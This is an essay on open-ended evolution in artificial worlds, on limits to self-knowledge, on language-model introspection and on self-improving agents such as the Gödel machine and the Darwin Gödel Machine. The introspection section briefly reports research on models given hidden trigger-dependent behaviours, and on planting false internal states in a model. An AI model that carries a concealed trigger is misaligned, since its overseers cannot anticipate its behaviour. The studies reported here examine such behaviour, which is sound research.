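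Interaction does help if both processes start from uniformly random bytes. Sampling has an advantage only when it uses knowledge of which bytes are useful, and people supplied that knowledge. The same is true of gradual mutation. When Knierim and colleagues changed 1% to 2% of the bytes at a time, roughly as the soup does, uniform mutations needed 200 to 440 million programs to produce a replicator, while the best-tuned mutations needed between 520,000 and 990,000. Some of this tuning seems to happen in the soup itself, since sampling bytes at the frequencies the soup writes them is also faster than running the soup.

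Random sampling can't fill the soup with replicators, however, because a program spreads only by overwriting others. Knierim and colleagues confirmed this by limiting mergers, in which the system copies together pieces of code it had not copied together before. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over. Even when copying was forbidden entirely and programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, replicators appeared in 40% of runs within 50 million epochs.

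Ashford and colleagues called the soup's replicators a close parallel to Barricelli's replicators, which formed when simpler elements combined. The results on mergers weaken that comparison, because a replicator in the soup doesn't have to be assembled from parts that evolved earlier. Knierim and colleagues still believe that biology makes powerful use of recombination, but they no longer consider interaction in BFF an effective model of it.

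The soup shows that self-replicators can arise easily under suitable laws. It provides much less evidence about later growth, because each program has a fixed length of 64 bytes, which limits its functional information to 512 bits.

### Hash Chemistry: larger patterns that do nothing new

An artificial world can let organisms grow instead of fixing their length. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews a family of models built to do this. In the latest model, an organism is any connected pattern of occupied cells on a square grid. The computer repeatedly picks two patterns and scores each with a hash function, which turns data of any size into a number that looks random. It then copies the higher-scoring pattern over the other, with some deaths and mutations. Because a pattern of any size can be scored, there is always a larger one that might score higher.

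On grids up to about 300 cells wide, the average pattern size stayed at two or three cells for 20,000 steps, but new patterns kept appearing without any clear slowdown. On larger grids, in about half to two-thirds of runs, one pattern went into sudden runaway growth until it covered about 65% of the space.

The runaway growth occurred because the computer chose competitors by picking occupied cells at random, so patterns with more cells took part in more contests. With 10,000 occupied cells, a pattern of three cells has a 0.06% chance of taking part in a given contest, while a pattern of 300 has about a 6% chance. Larger patterns therefore copied themselves more often whether or not they scored well. In the runaway runs, average scores tended to fall as average size rose. On small grids, the edges cut growing patterns off before they could dominate. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite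 edges so that the grid had no boundary, 29 of 30 runs showed runaway growth, even on small grids.

Size and the number of distinct patterns grew in these experiments, but the patterns gained no new abilities. The scores were also arbitrary. Horiguchi and Sayama describe size as a deliberately simple stand-in for complexity.

Another of their results is more relevant to open-endedness. On a smaller grid, they sometimes let the winner depend on the pair of patterns competing, as in rock-paper-scissors. Evolution then explored more types of pattern, because no single pattern could beat all the others. When every contest worked this way, patterns stayed small and simple. The results partly support Taylor's requirement for a continuing drive, but also show that constant disruption can prevent organisms from building on what they have.

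### Neural networks that copy themselves

In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026) gave every cell of a grid its own tiny neural network, which reads the neighbouring cells and sets its own cell's next state. Occasionally, a cell replaces its network with a mutated copy of a living neighbour's. There is no goal, but a cell dies if its network's output falls too low.

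In 20 of 24 long experiments, living cells persisted for 1,000 generations in all five repeats. In shorter runs, many visibly different types of cell coexisted at low mutation rates but there were few distinct networks, while high rates produced many distinct networks but nearly all cells looked alike. Jain and colleagues suggest that accumulated mutations push the networks' outputs to an extreme, where further changes have no visible effect.

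Genetic variety grew here, but none of it was shown to be useful. Jain and colleagues describe the process as drift among networks that keep their cells alive, not as adaptation. Every network has 44 adjustable numbers, so none can become larger than its ancestors. The researchers' measure of visible variety also illustrates Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection, because it sorts living cells into at most ten types and cannot detect any more.

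### Societies of language models

In *TerraLingua*, the organisms start with far more knowledge because each is an agent that runs on a large language model. The agents live on a grid, where they must find food before their energy runs out. They can talk, share or steal energy, and reproduce. They can also leave written notes, which the study calls artifacts, for others to read and revise. An agent lives for at most 100 steps, but its notes can remain after it dies.

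In the standard version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average, and agents repeatedly built on older notes. In one sequence, proposals to cooperate led to an energy-sharing protocol and then a detailed plan. According to a separate language model's reconstruction of which notes had influenced which, the longest chain of influence averaged 175 notes. This is real accumulation, of a kind that Borg and colleagues consider rare in nonhuman animals.

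It is less clear whether the accumulated culture was useful. Agents used written markers to find their way and locate food, and they cooperated more when they could read one another's notes. But populations survived longer, 2,251 steps on average, in a version where nobody could read existing notes. The researchers think reading notes made the agents' decisions harder. That is plausible, but it means the culture did not improve survival overall.

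Novelty was also rare. Most notes scored zero, and only about 0.4% in the standard version reached the medium or high range. Notes in the standard version were somewhat more complex than those in the version without reading (0.68 versus 0.60). These complexity scores combine features such as vocabulary and sentence structure and are averaged over all the notes in a run, so they don't show whether complexity rose over time. A long, elaborate note may also be no more useful than a short one.

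The agents' starting knowledge makes the results harder to interpret. They wrote a "collaboration wiki" and political manifestos, but their language model had learned from human writing, which contains many of both. The model's parameters never changed during a run. The notes also couldn't change the physical world, so agents could write about a tool but not build one. *TerraLingua* is good evidence that language models can extend a shared written record, but not that a society of them would keep inventing more capable things.

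### What would count as a demonstration

None of these systems has shown sustained growth in functional complexity. Function grew in Avida, but only up to the end of a list that people wrote. Geb's complexity kept growing as Channon enlarged its world, but very slowly. The newer systems produced more copies, larger patterns, more varied genes or longer chains of notes, but without evidence that their members were becoming steadily more capable.

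One explanation is that the experiments have been too small. The soup contains about $10^5$ programs, while Earth has about $10^{30}$ living microbes. Small size could reasonably explain why growth is slow in a world where it continues, but it is a poor explanation for worlds that stop early, such as Barricelli's row of numbers, which settled into a cycle with no sign that more time would help. Even where scale does help, it may not be enough. If the logarithmic relation in Geb held generally, a trillionfold increase in size would add only about 40 times as much complexity as a single doubling. Taylor's view that most artificial worlds lack some essential ingredient therefore seems more likely than the view that they are only too small.

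A convincing demonstration would need to measure function directly. Researchers could disable parts of an organism to find out which ones matter, as Lenski's team did with Avida. The organisms would have to evolve useful abilities beyond any list the designers wrote in advance, and the result would have to recur in independent runs. To judge whether a rise in complexity is likely to last, researchers could use the curve-fitting test that Lenski's group applied to bacteria. They could also double the available memory. If complexity still stopped at the same level, the limit would come from the design rather than the size of the computer.

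None of these systems has evolved a model of its own origin either. A Tierra program reads its own code to copy it, but that code describes only the program itself. The agents in *TerraLingua* could write about their ancestors, but their language model had already learned about ancestry and evolution from people, so an accurate account would not show that the society had worked it out for itself.

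A fair test would start with organisms that have no knowledge of their origins, in a world that preserves traces of the past. Researchers could bring two populations to nearly the same present state by different routes, leave each with its own fossils, and log each population's true history. If the populations evolved different accounts of their past, and each account matched that population's log, they would have models of their own origins.

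## Can a system give a true account of itself and its origin?

No artificial world has yet evolved a model of its own origin. Several theorems prove that a system can't know everything about itself, but they don't explain why this hasn't happened. A system can still contain a complete description of its own structure, and none of the theorems rules out a correct but incomplete theory of where it came from.

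### A complete description can fit inside the system

Von Neumann's machine avoided an endless regress of descriptions by using one description in two ways, and a program can do the same. This program, in the language Python, prints its own text:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template as `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap for quoted text, `\n` is a line break, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. The output is `s = `, then the template in quotation marks, then `print(s % s)` on a new line, which is exactly the text of the program.

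A small change makes the program use its description instead of printing it:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

This version rebuilds its own text, counts the characters (including the line break) and prints 50, which is correct. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved in his recursion theorem that, for every procedure that takes a program's text as input, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. A program can therefore compress itself or check itself for errors. It can also simulate itself, but a simulation of its entire run would contain another such simulation, and so would never finish.

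In both examples a programmer supplied the description. Calude, Campbell and colleagues call this a "passive" self-description in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (2008). They credit von Neumann with distinguishing it from an "active" one, which a system obtains by inspecting itself. They argue that a finite system can contain a passive description but can't in general obtain an active one.

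One reason is that a test can disturb what it measures. If a machine has two hidden settings and reading either one resets the other, a tester can learn only one of the original settings. The other reason is that no method can work out the rule behind every possible behaviour. The physicist Karl Svozil explains this in *Physical Unknowables* with a machine that misleads a given guesser. It might print zeros until the guesser concludes that the rule is "always zero", and then print a one. The machine breaks each new rule the guesser settles on, and a guesser who never settles on a rule hasn't found it either.

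These arguments rule out a method that always works, but a particular system may still succeed. In 1977 Richard Laing described automata that reproduced by inspecting their own parts, without a stored description. Such automata don't have to infer their parts from their behaviour. But even a perfect description of their parts isn't a model of how they originated.

### What a system cannot know about itself

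In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a machine can't fully predict its own future, even if the world is deterministic. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish three arguments in his papers. Two suggest that a predictor can't describe its own act of describing and can't hold enough information about itself. Popper discussed Tristram Shandy, the narrator of an eighteenth-century novel, who writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives. If he needed a year to record each day, then after 40 years he would have recorded 40 days and be further behind than ever.

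Popper's remaining argument used Kurt Gödel's proof that some mathematical questions are undecidable within a given formal system. Popper argued that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer such a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that its builder could make it return an error message to every mathematical question, and the computer could easily predict that response.

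They prefer a simpler argument, in which a predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper and a second machine reads the slip and outputs the other digit. Whatever the predictor writes will be wrong, however much computing power it has. It may still be able to work out what will happen. If it always writes 0 when it can't find a right answer, it can work out that the second machine will output 1, but writing 1 would make that false.

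Takács concludes from this kind of paradox that scientific determinism contradicts itself. That seems too strong. As Rummens and Cuypers point out, both machines can follow fixed laws throughout, and an observer outside their universe could predict everything they do. The paradox arises because a prediction made inside the universe affects the outcome.

Wolpert found a limit that doesn't need a second machine. Wolpert, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II*, proves that no physical computer is predictable to itself. In simplified form, the proof goes as follows:

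1. Suppose that for every yes-or-no question about its own answer, a computer has some starting state that guarantees a correct reply.
2. One such question is "Will your answer to this question be no?"
3. If the computer answers yes, its answer is not no, so it is wrong.
4. If it answers no, its answer is no, so the correct reply was yes, and it is wrong again.
5. No starting state can therefore guarantee a correct reply, which contradicts the supposition.

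The same problem affects knowledge of the past. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) treats observation, prediction and memory as versions of a single process, in which someone sets up a device and it then gives an answer. Suppose a computer will display yes or no at noon today. If the laws of physics fix both the future and the past, each possible state of the universe at noon yesterday leads to one of those answers. Let H be the set of states that lead to yes. If the question is whether the universe was outside H at noon yesterday, the computer's answer must be wrong, because it displays yes only if the universe was inside H and no only if it was outside. This is true even if someone programmed the computer with all the relevant facts.

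The limits in Wolpert (2017), *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, hold whatever the laws of physics are, even for machines that can compute more than any ordinary computer. Wolpert also proved that two computers can't each reliably predict the other if someone can choose their inputs independently. A designer and its successor therefore couldn't both predict each other perfectly.

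Thomas Breuer's *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) proves that an observer inside a system can't distinguish all of the system's present states. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) notes that in the classical case this is because the observer has fewer independently variable parts than the whole system. Suppose a system has ten on-off switches, and three of them make up the observer's records. The whole system has 1,024 possible states but the records have only eight, so each record must stand for an average of 128 states of the whole.

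Speed is another limit. Calude and colleagues show that no computer can always predict the result of a computation before the computation ends. Suppose the fastest program for some result takes 1,000 steps. A predictor that reached the same result in 900 steps would be a faster program, which contradicts the assumption that the first was the fastest.

### Why a partial theory of origins is still possible

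These limits apply to a complete account, or to a device that could answer every question. People who study their origins need much less. Wolpert also proved that for any list of questions that each have more than one possible answer, some possible device could answer them all correctly. The proof doesn't show how to build such a device, or whether anyone could. But it means the impossible questions are special cases, which Wolpert constructs from the device's own answer. The date when bacteria and other microbes last shared an ancestor doesn't depend on what a biologist will say about it. According to Scientific American, the physicist Philippe Binder suggested that researchers who seek unified laws can hope only for a "theory of almost everything".

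A partial theory also avoids the problem of size. In the example of the ten switches, one of the observer's three switches could correctly record whether most of the other seven are on. That record would be true even though it leaves out nearly everything else about them. Tristram Shandy could have kept up with his life if he had written one page a year. The theory of natural selection fits in a few pages because it leaves out almost every birth and death, and it applies to species nobody has examined yet.

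A person who reads a prediction about their own behavior can defy it, but reading a theory of evolution can't change their ancestry. The paradox of the slip of paper therefore doesn't arise for ordinary claims about origins.

### Many pasts can lead to the same present

A more practical problem for historical knowledge is that evidence disappears. Suppose three lamps are each on or off, and at the next step they all switch to the state most of them were in. Four of the eight possible starting states lead to all three lamps being on. Someone who sees three lit lamps can rule out the other four, but however intelligent they are, they can't work out which of the remaining four was the actual starting state.

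The laws of physics may preserve that information in the motion of atoms or in light that has left the Earth, but no one can recover it from there. A historian needs traces that survive in a readable form. In 2022 researchers reported DNA from Greenland that was about two million years old, the oldest recovered at that time, but its age is less than a thousandth of the history of life.

Living organisms carry copies of much older genes, but mutations gradually overwrite them. In the simplest model, every letter of DNA is equally likely to change into any of the other three. If two sequences are separated by an average of $d$ changes per letter, the expected share of letters that differ is

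$$p=\tfrac34\left(1-e^{-4d/3}\right).$$

The table applies this to a gene of 1,000 letters.

| Average changes per letter | Letters that differ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94 |
| 1 | 552 |
| 3 | 736 |
| 5 | 749 |
| Unrelated random sequences | 750 |

The number of differences is a good guide to how long ago the sequences separated after 0.1 changes per letter, but it is nearly useless after three. Between three changes per letter and five, the expected number of differences rises by only 13, and chance alone typically shifts the count by about 14. Biologists who study the earliest life therefore combine evidence from many genes that change very slowly.

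### How much humans have worked out

The last universal common ancestor (LUCA) is the most recent organism from which all known cellular life descends. No fossil of it has been identified, but in 2024 Edmund Moody and colleagues estimated that it lived about 4.2 billion years ago and had around 2,600 protein-coding genes, about the same number as many modern bacteria.

To estimate LUCA's genes, Moody and colleagues compared 350 species of bacteria with 350 of archaea, the other main group of simple microbes. A gene found throughout both groups probably came from LUCA, but the origin of a gene found in many bacteria and only a few archaea is ambiguous. LUCA may have had the gene and most archaea later lost it, or it may have passed from one group to the other much later. For each gene, they built a family tree, compared it with the tree of species, and calculated how likely LUCA was to have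 had the gene, allowing for duplications, losses and transfers between species. They then estimated the size of LUCA's whole genome from the relation between gene families and genome size in modern microbes.

Moody and colleagues could identify far fewer genes than they estimated the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) had. Only about 400 gene families had at least a 75% chance of having been present. These suggest that LUCA lived without oxygen, probably got energy from hydrogen and carbon dioxide, and had defences against viruses. In 2016 another team, which used stricter rules for excluding genes that had moved between lineages, had identified 355 protein families. Both teams inferred an organism that used hydrogen, but Moody and colleagues inferred a larger and more self-sufficient one.

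The age estimate depends on genes that had already duplicated before LUCA. Since LUCA passed on both copies, a tree that includes them shows every later split between species twice. A fossil that dates a split can therefore be used in two places on the tree, which gives the calculation more dates to work from and lets it extend back to LUCA. The fossils set minimum ages for some branches, and the collision that formed the Moon, about 4.5 billion years ago, sets a maximum for all of them. The resulting range was 4.09 to 4.33 billion years. That range doesn't account for possible errors in the model of how genes change, and there are few reliable fossils from the first billion years.

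Life existed before LUCA, which already had ribosomes, a genetic code and thousands of genes. Moody and colleagues inferred that LUCA lived among other organisms, whose lineages have since died out. The pairs of duplicated genes provide a little information about its ancestors, but comparisons among living species can't go much further back, and very little rock survives from that time. Researchers don't know how the first molecules that copied themselves formed, how the genetic code began, or in what order copying, metabolism and membranes came together.

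Chemists try to fill the gap by making the parts of a cell from simpler substances under conditions that might have existed on the early Earth. Nobody has yet made an evolving cell from simple chemicals. Doing so would show one way life could have started, but other routes might lead to the same kind of cell, so it wouldn't establish which one life took.

Humans therefore have a model of their own origin that is well supported for about the last four billion years, though increasingly vague towards the beginning of that period, and mostly conjecture before it. Building it took a scientific community with instruments and written records, because no individual could have collected all the evidence.

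### What language models can report about themselves

A language model can give a fluent account of how it was made, but this is poor evidence of self-knowledge because its training text contains many such accounts. In December 2024, for example, users found that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as OpenAI's ChatGPT, probably because V3 had learned from text that included ChatGPT's answers.

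Researchers can test a model's self-knowledge by giving it a new trait that no existing text could describe. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without naming it. In one set of examples, the answer was always the riskier of two options, but no words for risk appeared. The model trained on them then described itself as bolder and more risk-seeking. Another model, trained to write computer code with security flaws, reported that its code was insecure. Some models behaved differently only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. In multiple-choice tests, these were more likely than comparison models to report that their behaviour depended on something unusual, but they generally couldn't name the trigger.

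Dillon Plunkett and colleagues ran a more precise, numerical test in 2025. They trained two OpenAI models to make choices, such as between flats or between holidays, using randomly generated weights for features like quiet or natural light. They then asked the models how much each feature mattered. The reported weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights the models actually used, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Training the models on other examples of accurate self-reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. Since the weights were random, the models couldn't have found them in human writing.

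Such a self-description carries real information about what training did, but a model can produce it without examining itself. In another 2025 study, Matthew Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding a single fixed pattern to a model's internal activity could account for most of a trained behaviour and the matching self-description. Training on risky choices may simply make words such as "bold" more likely everywhere, including when the model describes itself.

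A better test of self-knowledge compares the model with a well-informed outsider. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second word. A 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama was right 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. Llama therefore seemed to have some access to itself that GPT-4o lacked, though this advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage in 2025, when they tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. A model's reports matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model.

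### Detecting a planted thought

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models could detect changes in their internal states. He recorded the pattern of activity for a concept, such as bread or shouting, then added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most suitable strength and position. It almost never claimed to detect one when he had added nothing. The model missed patterns that were too weak and gave confused answers when they were too strong.

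The model couldn't have got the right answer by reading its own earlier output, because it usually reported the thought before writing anything related to it. But the model failed in 80% of trials, and Lindsey found that models often added details about their experience that he couldn't verify.

In another experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended and invent a reason for it. The model was apparently checking its earlier internal states, so it was easy to give it a false history by altering them.

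In 2026 Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection test on large open models. They concluded that the models could detect something unusual but couldn't reliably identify it. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A model may therefore have only a limited view of its own thoughts.

These abilities may improve, since the stronger models in Lindsey's study generally did better. But even a model with a perfect score would be describing only its present state or habits. Betley's models came closest to modeling their own origins, because training had produced the habits they described. Still, someone can know that they are cautious without knowing what made them cautious.

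### How to tell discovery from being told

The test suggested for evolved organisms, which gives them different pasts and checks their accounts against a log, could be adapted to language models. Researchers could put many copies of a model through the same six stages of training in a random order, adjust the copies until ordinary tests couldn't distinguish them, and ask each one for its order. There are 720 possible orders, so a guess would rarely be right. If a copy did much better than chance, and also better than another model that could see only its answers, it would have some access to its past. If all the copies failed, the adjustment might have erased the evidence, so the researchers would also need to check whether an analyst with full access to the parameters could recover the order.

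Success would show that a model can read its own particular history, but not that it had discovered that it came from training. To test for that discovery, researchers would need a learner whose data contained nothing about machine learning or its own makers. Old versions of its parameters could give it evidence of its past, and it would also need some way to run experiments.

A system's account of its origin should predict evidence that the system has not seen. Palaeontologists expected animals between fish and the first four-limbed vertebrates to appear in rocks about 375 million years old. They searched rocks of that age in Arctic Canada and, in 2004, found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with wrist-like bones in its fins. Researchers could test a system in the same way by withholding some of its old versions, asking it what those versions could and couldn't do, and then running them to check.

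## Can a system design a successor better than itself?

An engineer can improve a machine without knowing its origins, but needs some reason to expect that the new version will be better. Such a reason is harder to find when the new version is meant to think better than the engineer. If a programmer could predict every move a chess program would make, the programmer could play equally well by making those moves. A program that plays better than its programmer must therefore make moves the programmer can't foresee. The programmer can still expect it to win, because it searches for winning moves and looks further ahead than its opponents.

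The designer of a smarter successor can't check the successor's choices in advance, so it has to trust them on general grounds, such as the successor's goal and how it makes decisions. Anyone can test a chess program by having it play a thousand games and counting its wins. It is much harder to test a successor that will go on to design successors of its own, and a flaw in how it makes decisions could pass to every later generation.

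### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's solution was to require a proof. His paper *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. According to *2006* (2007), a later essay on the history of AI, the original software contains:

- axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and whatever its makers know about the environment
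- a utility function that its makers choose, such as the total reward the machine can expect in future
- a proof searcher, which tries pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a proof that using the program to rewrite the software would increase utility.

Software can contain axioms about itself for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

Suppose the machine sorts lists by comparing every item with every other, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 items. Repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists takes about 10,000. A proof searcher could find this kind of improvement because the second method provably needs fewer steps. The machine can also replace its proof searcher.

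Before a Gödel machine rewrites its own code, it has to prove that it would not do better by continuing to search for a different rewrite. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* concludes that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck in a local optimum. This guarantee depends on the machine's axioms and utility function. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a proven improvement could still be a mistake.

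*New Millennium AI* also claims that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people won't find one either. That is true only of people who insist on proof, and engineers often adopt changes because they tried them and they worked. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI that writes software. Nobody can prove in advance whether the tool will help the AI or confuse it, since the tool may have been designed for a different set-up.

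### Löb's theorem and a chain of weaker agents

A machine that requires proof also has trouble trusting a successor that requires proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), where they call an agent "tiling" if it approves building agents very similar to itself, which creates a repeating pattern.

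The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $T$ be a formal system that can do arithmetic and reason about its own proofs, and let $\Box C$ mean "$T$ proves $C$". It might seem harmless for $T$ to prove that if it proves some claim $C$, then $C$ is true. Löb showed that $T$ can do this only if it can already prove $C$:

$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box C\rightarrow C,\ \text{ then } T\vdash C.$$

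The proof uses a sentence $L$ that means "if $T$ proves $L$, then $C$ is true". It runs as follows:

1. Suppose $T$ proves $L$. Then $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $C$". It can also check its own proof, so it proves "$T$ proves $L$". Together these give a proof of $C$.
2. $T$ can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves that if it proves $L$, it proves $C$. We assumed it also proves that if it proves $C$, then $C$ is true. It therefore proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $C$".
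3. That sentence is $L$, so $T$ has proved $L$.
4. $T$ can check this proof too, so it proves "$T$ proves $L$", and $C$ follows.

If $T$ could prove, for every claim, that the claim is true whenever $T$ proves it, then $T$ would prove every claim, including 0 = 1.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in $T$ that the action will achieve its goal. It is considering a faster successor with the same goal and the same rule. It doesn't know what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will have a proof in $T$ for every action. To approve the successor, it has to show that whenever such a proof exists, the action really will achieve the goal. By Löb's theorem, it can show this only for actions it can already prove will achieve the goal. It would have to do the successor's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter one.

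The agent can avoid this problem if the successor uses a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic. $T_1$ adds the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, $T_2$ adds the same assumption about $T_1$, and $T_3$ adds it about $T_2$.

| Agent | System it reasons in | Strongest system it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| First | $T_3$ | $T_2$ |
| Second | $T_2$ | $T_1$ |
| Third | $T_1$ | $T_0$ |
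| Fourth | $T_0$ | none of these |

Each agent may be faster than the last, but it can prove less. For example, $T_1$ can prove that $T_0$ is free of contradictions, which $T_0$ itself can't prove. The fourth agent can't approve a successor by this method. Starting with $T_{1000}$ would allow 1,000 successors instead of three, but the chain would still end.

The Gödel machine faces the same difficulty. After most rewrites it could still rewrite itself again, so to evaluate a rewrite it has to reason about what its later proofs will lead it to do. Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees that any rewrite the machine accepts is optimal, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will be able to accept one.

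### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, though they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. In one method, each agent reasons about an unspecified number of remaining levels and assumes one fewer for its successor. All the agents can then follow the same rule, and none has to be the last.

Self-trust of this kind can go wrong in another way, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. It proves that its successor will make sure of this, so it doesn't press the button itself. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

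Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can hold almost accurate beliefs about the probabilities it assigns. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and learns to trust its own future judgments. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. These results concern what a system should believe, but a designer also needs a rule for choosing which successor to build.

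Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a designer from trusting a successor on good but inconclusive evidence, but small risks accumulate. If each successor has a 99% chance of keeping the original goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations. At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. A long line of successors therefore needs either extremely reliable designers or a way to find and reverse their mistakes.

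### From proof to testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of proving that they are useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its parameters never changed. The agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

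1. It picks a parent from an archive of working agents. High scores and few previous offspring improve an agent's chances, but any agent in the archive can be a parent.
2. A language model reads logs of the parent's test results and proposes one improvement. The researchers wrote the prompt for this step, and the system can't change it.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
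4. The new agent tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and tries 50 more. The best agents then try another 140 on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects.

The best agent solved 50% of the tasks in the researchers' subset of SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were ordinary engineering improvements, such as letting later agents replace a single passage instead of a whole file, or try a task several times and pick the best attempt.

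The scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) cites a human-designed agent that used a newer model and solved 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark used in these experiments. The comparisons between versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine are more informative. For these, Zhang and colleagues removed or changed one part of the system at a time.

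| Version | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |
| Fixed designer: the starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Always modify the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, a bad change handicapped every later agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so always keeping only the best agent would have ended that lineage. Evolution in Avida likewise reached its hardest function through a mutation that temporarily reduced fitness.

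The version with a fixed designer is the most relevant to Good's argument, because its new agents never became designers. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. More than half of the gain therefore required only repeated attempts by the original designer. The rest is evidence that the new agents were better designers. So is the share of offspring that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% with the fixed designer.

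The improvements partly transferred to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, while the starting agent scored 19%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one percentage point. A gain this small is weak evidence of transfer, though Zhang and colleagues count it as support.

They also assume that an agent that gets better at programming tasks gets better at improving itself. This is plausible because self-improvement is a programming task, but fixing a known fault is different from deciding what to improve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that addresses this difference. It chooses parents by how productive their clade is, meaning the agent and all its descendants, so an agent with an ordinary score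 can be a valuable parent if its descendants do well. This criterion is closer to what matters in Chalmers's argument, which depends on how good a system's successors are.

### Editing the designer as well

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a coding-specific prompt to propose improvements. People have to rewrite it for other tasks, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026), the system can edit this prompt as well. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the assigned work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's initial instruction was simply to modify any part of the code.

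In one experiment, hyperagents evolved to predict whether conferences had accepted machine-learning papers and to write reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. Their accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71%, compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewer, and their robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero on papers because it formatted its answers incorrectly, so part of the improvement came from learning the format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose prompt people had rewritten for these tasks scored 59% and 0.348. The differences between its scores and those of the hyperagents could be due to chance.

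In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether the designers had improved. They gave the evolved hyperagents an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to produce a better grader, without editing itself. The researchers also transferred the hyperagents' two parts separately.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in accuracy |
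|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Task agent only | 10 percentage points |
| Meta agent only | 62 percentage points |
| Both | 63 percentage points |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The corresponding agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain, even though people had customised their prompt for the earlier tasks. This is better evidence of improved design ability than a rising benchmark score, because the improved designers had not evolved to do this task.

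The gain is less impressive than it looks. The initial grader scored zero because it also used the wrong format, and a grader that used the right format and guessed at random among the four possible grades would have scored about 25%. There is good evidence that earlier experience gave hyperagents a head start, but only weak evidence that it raised their final level. After 200 rounds of editing themselves, hyperagents from earlier runs reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance.

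Some meta agents had written code to track the scores of successive generations and keep notes on them. According to one note, generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh, while generation 64 was better balanced. According to a later note, changes in generation 65 had led to a reviewer that accepted 94% of papers.

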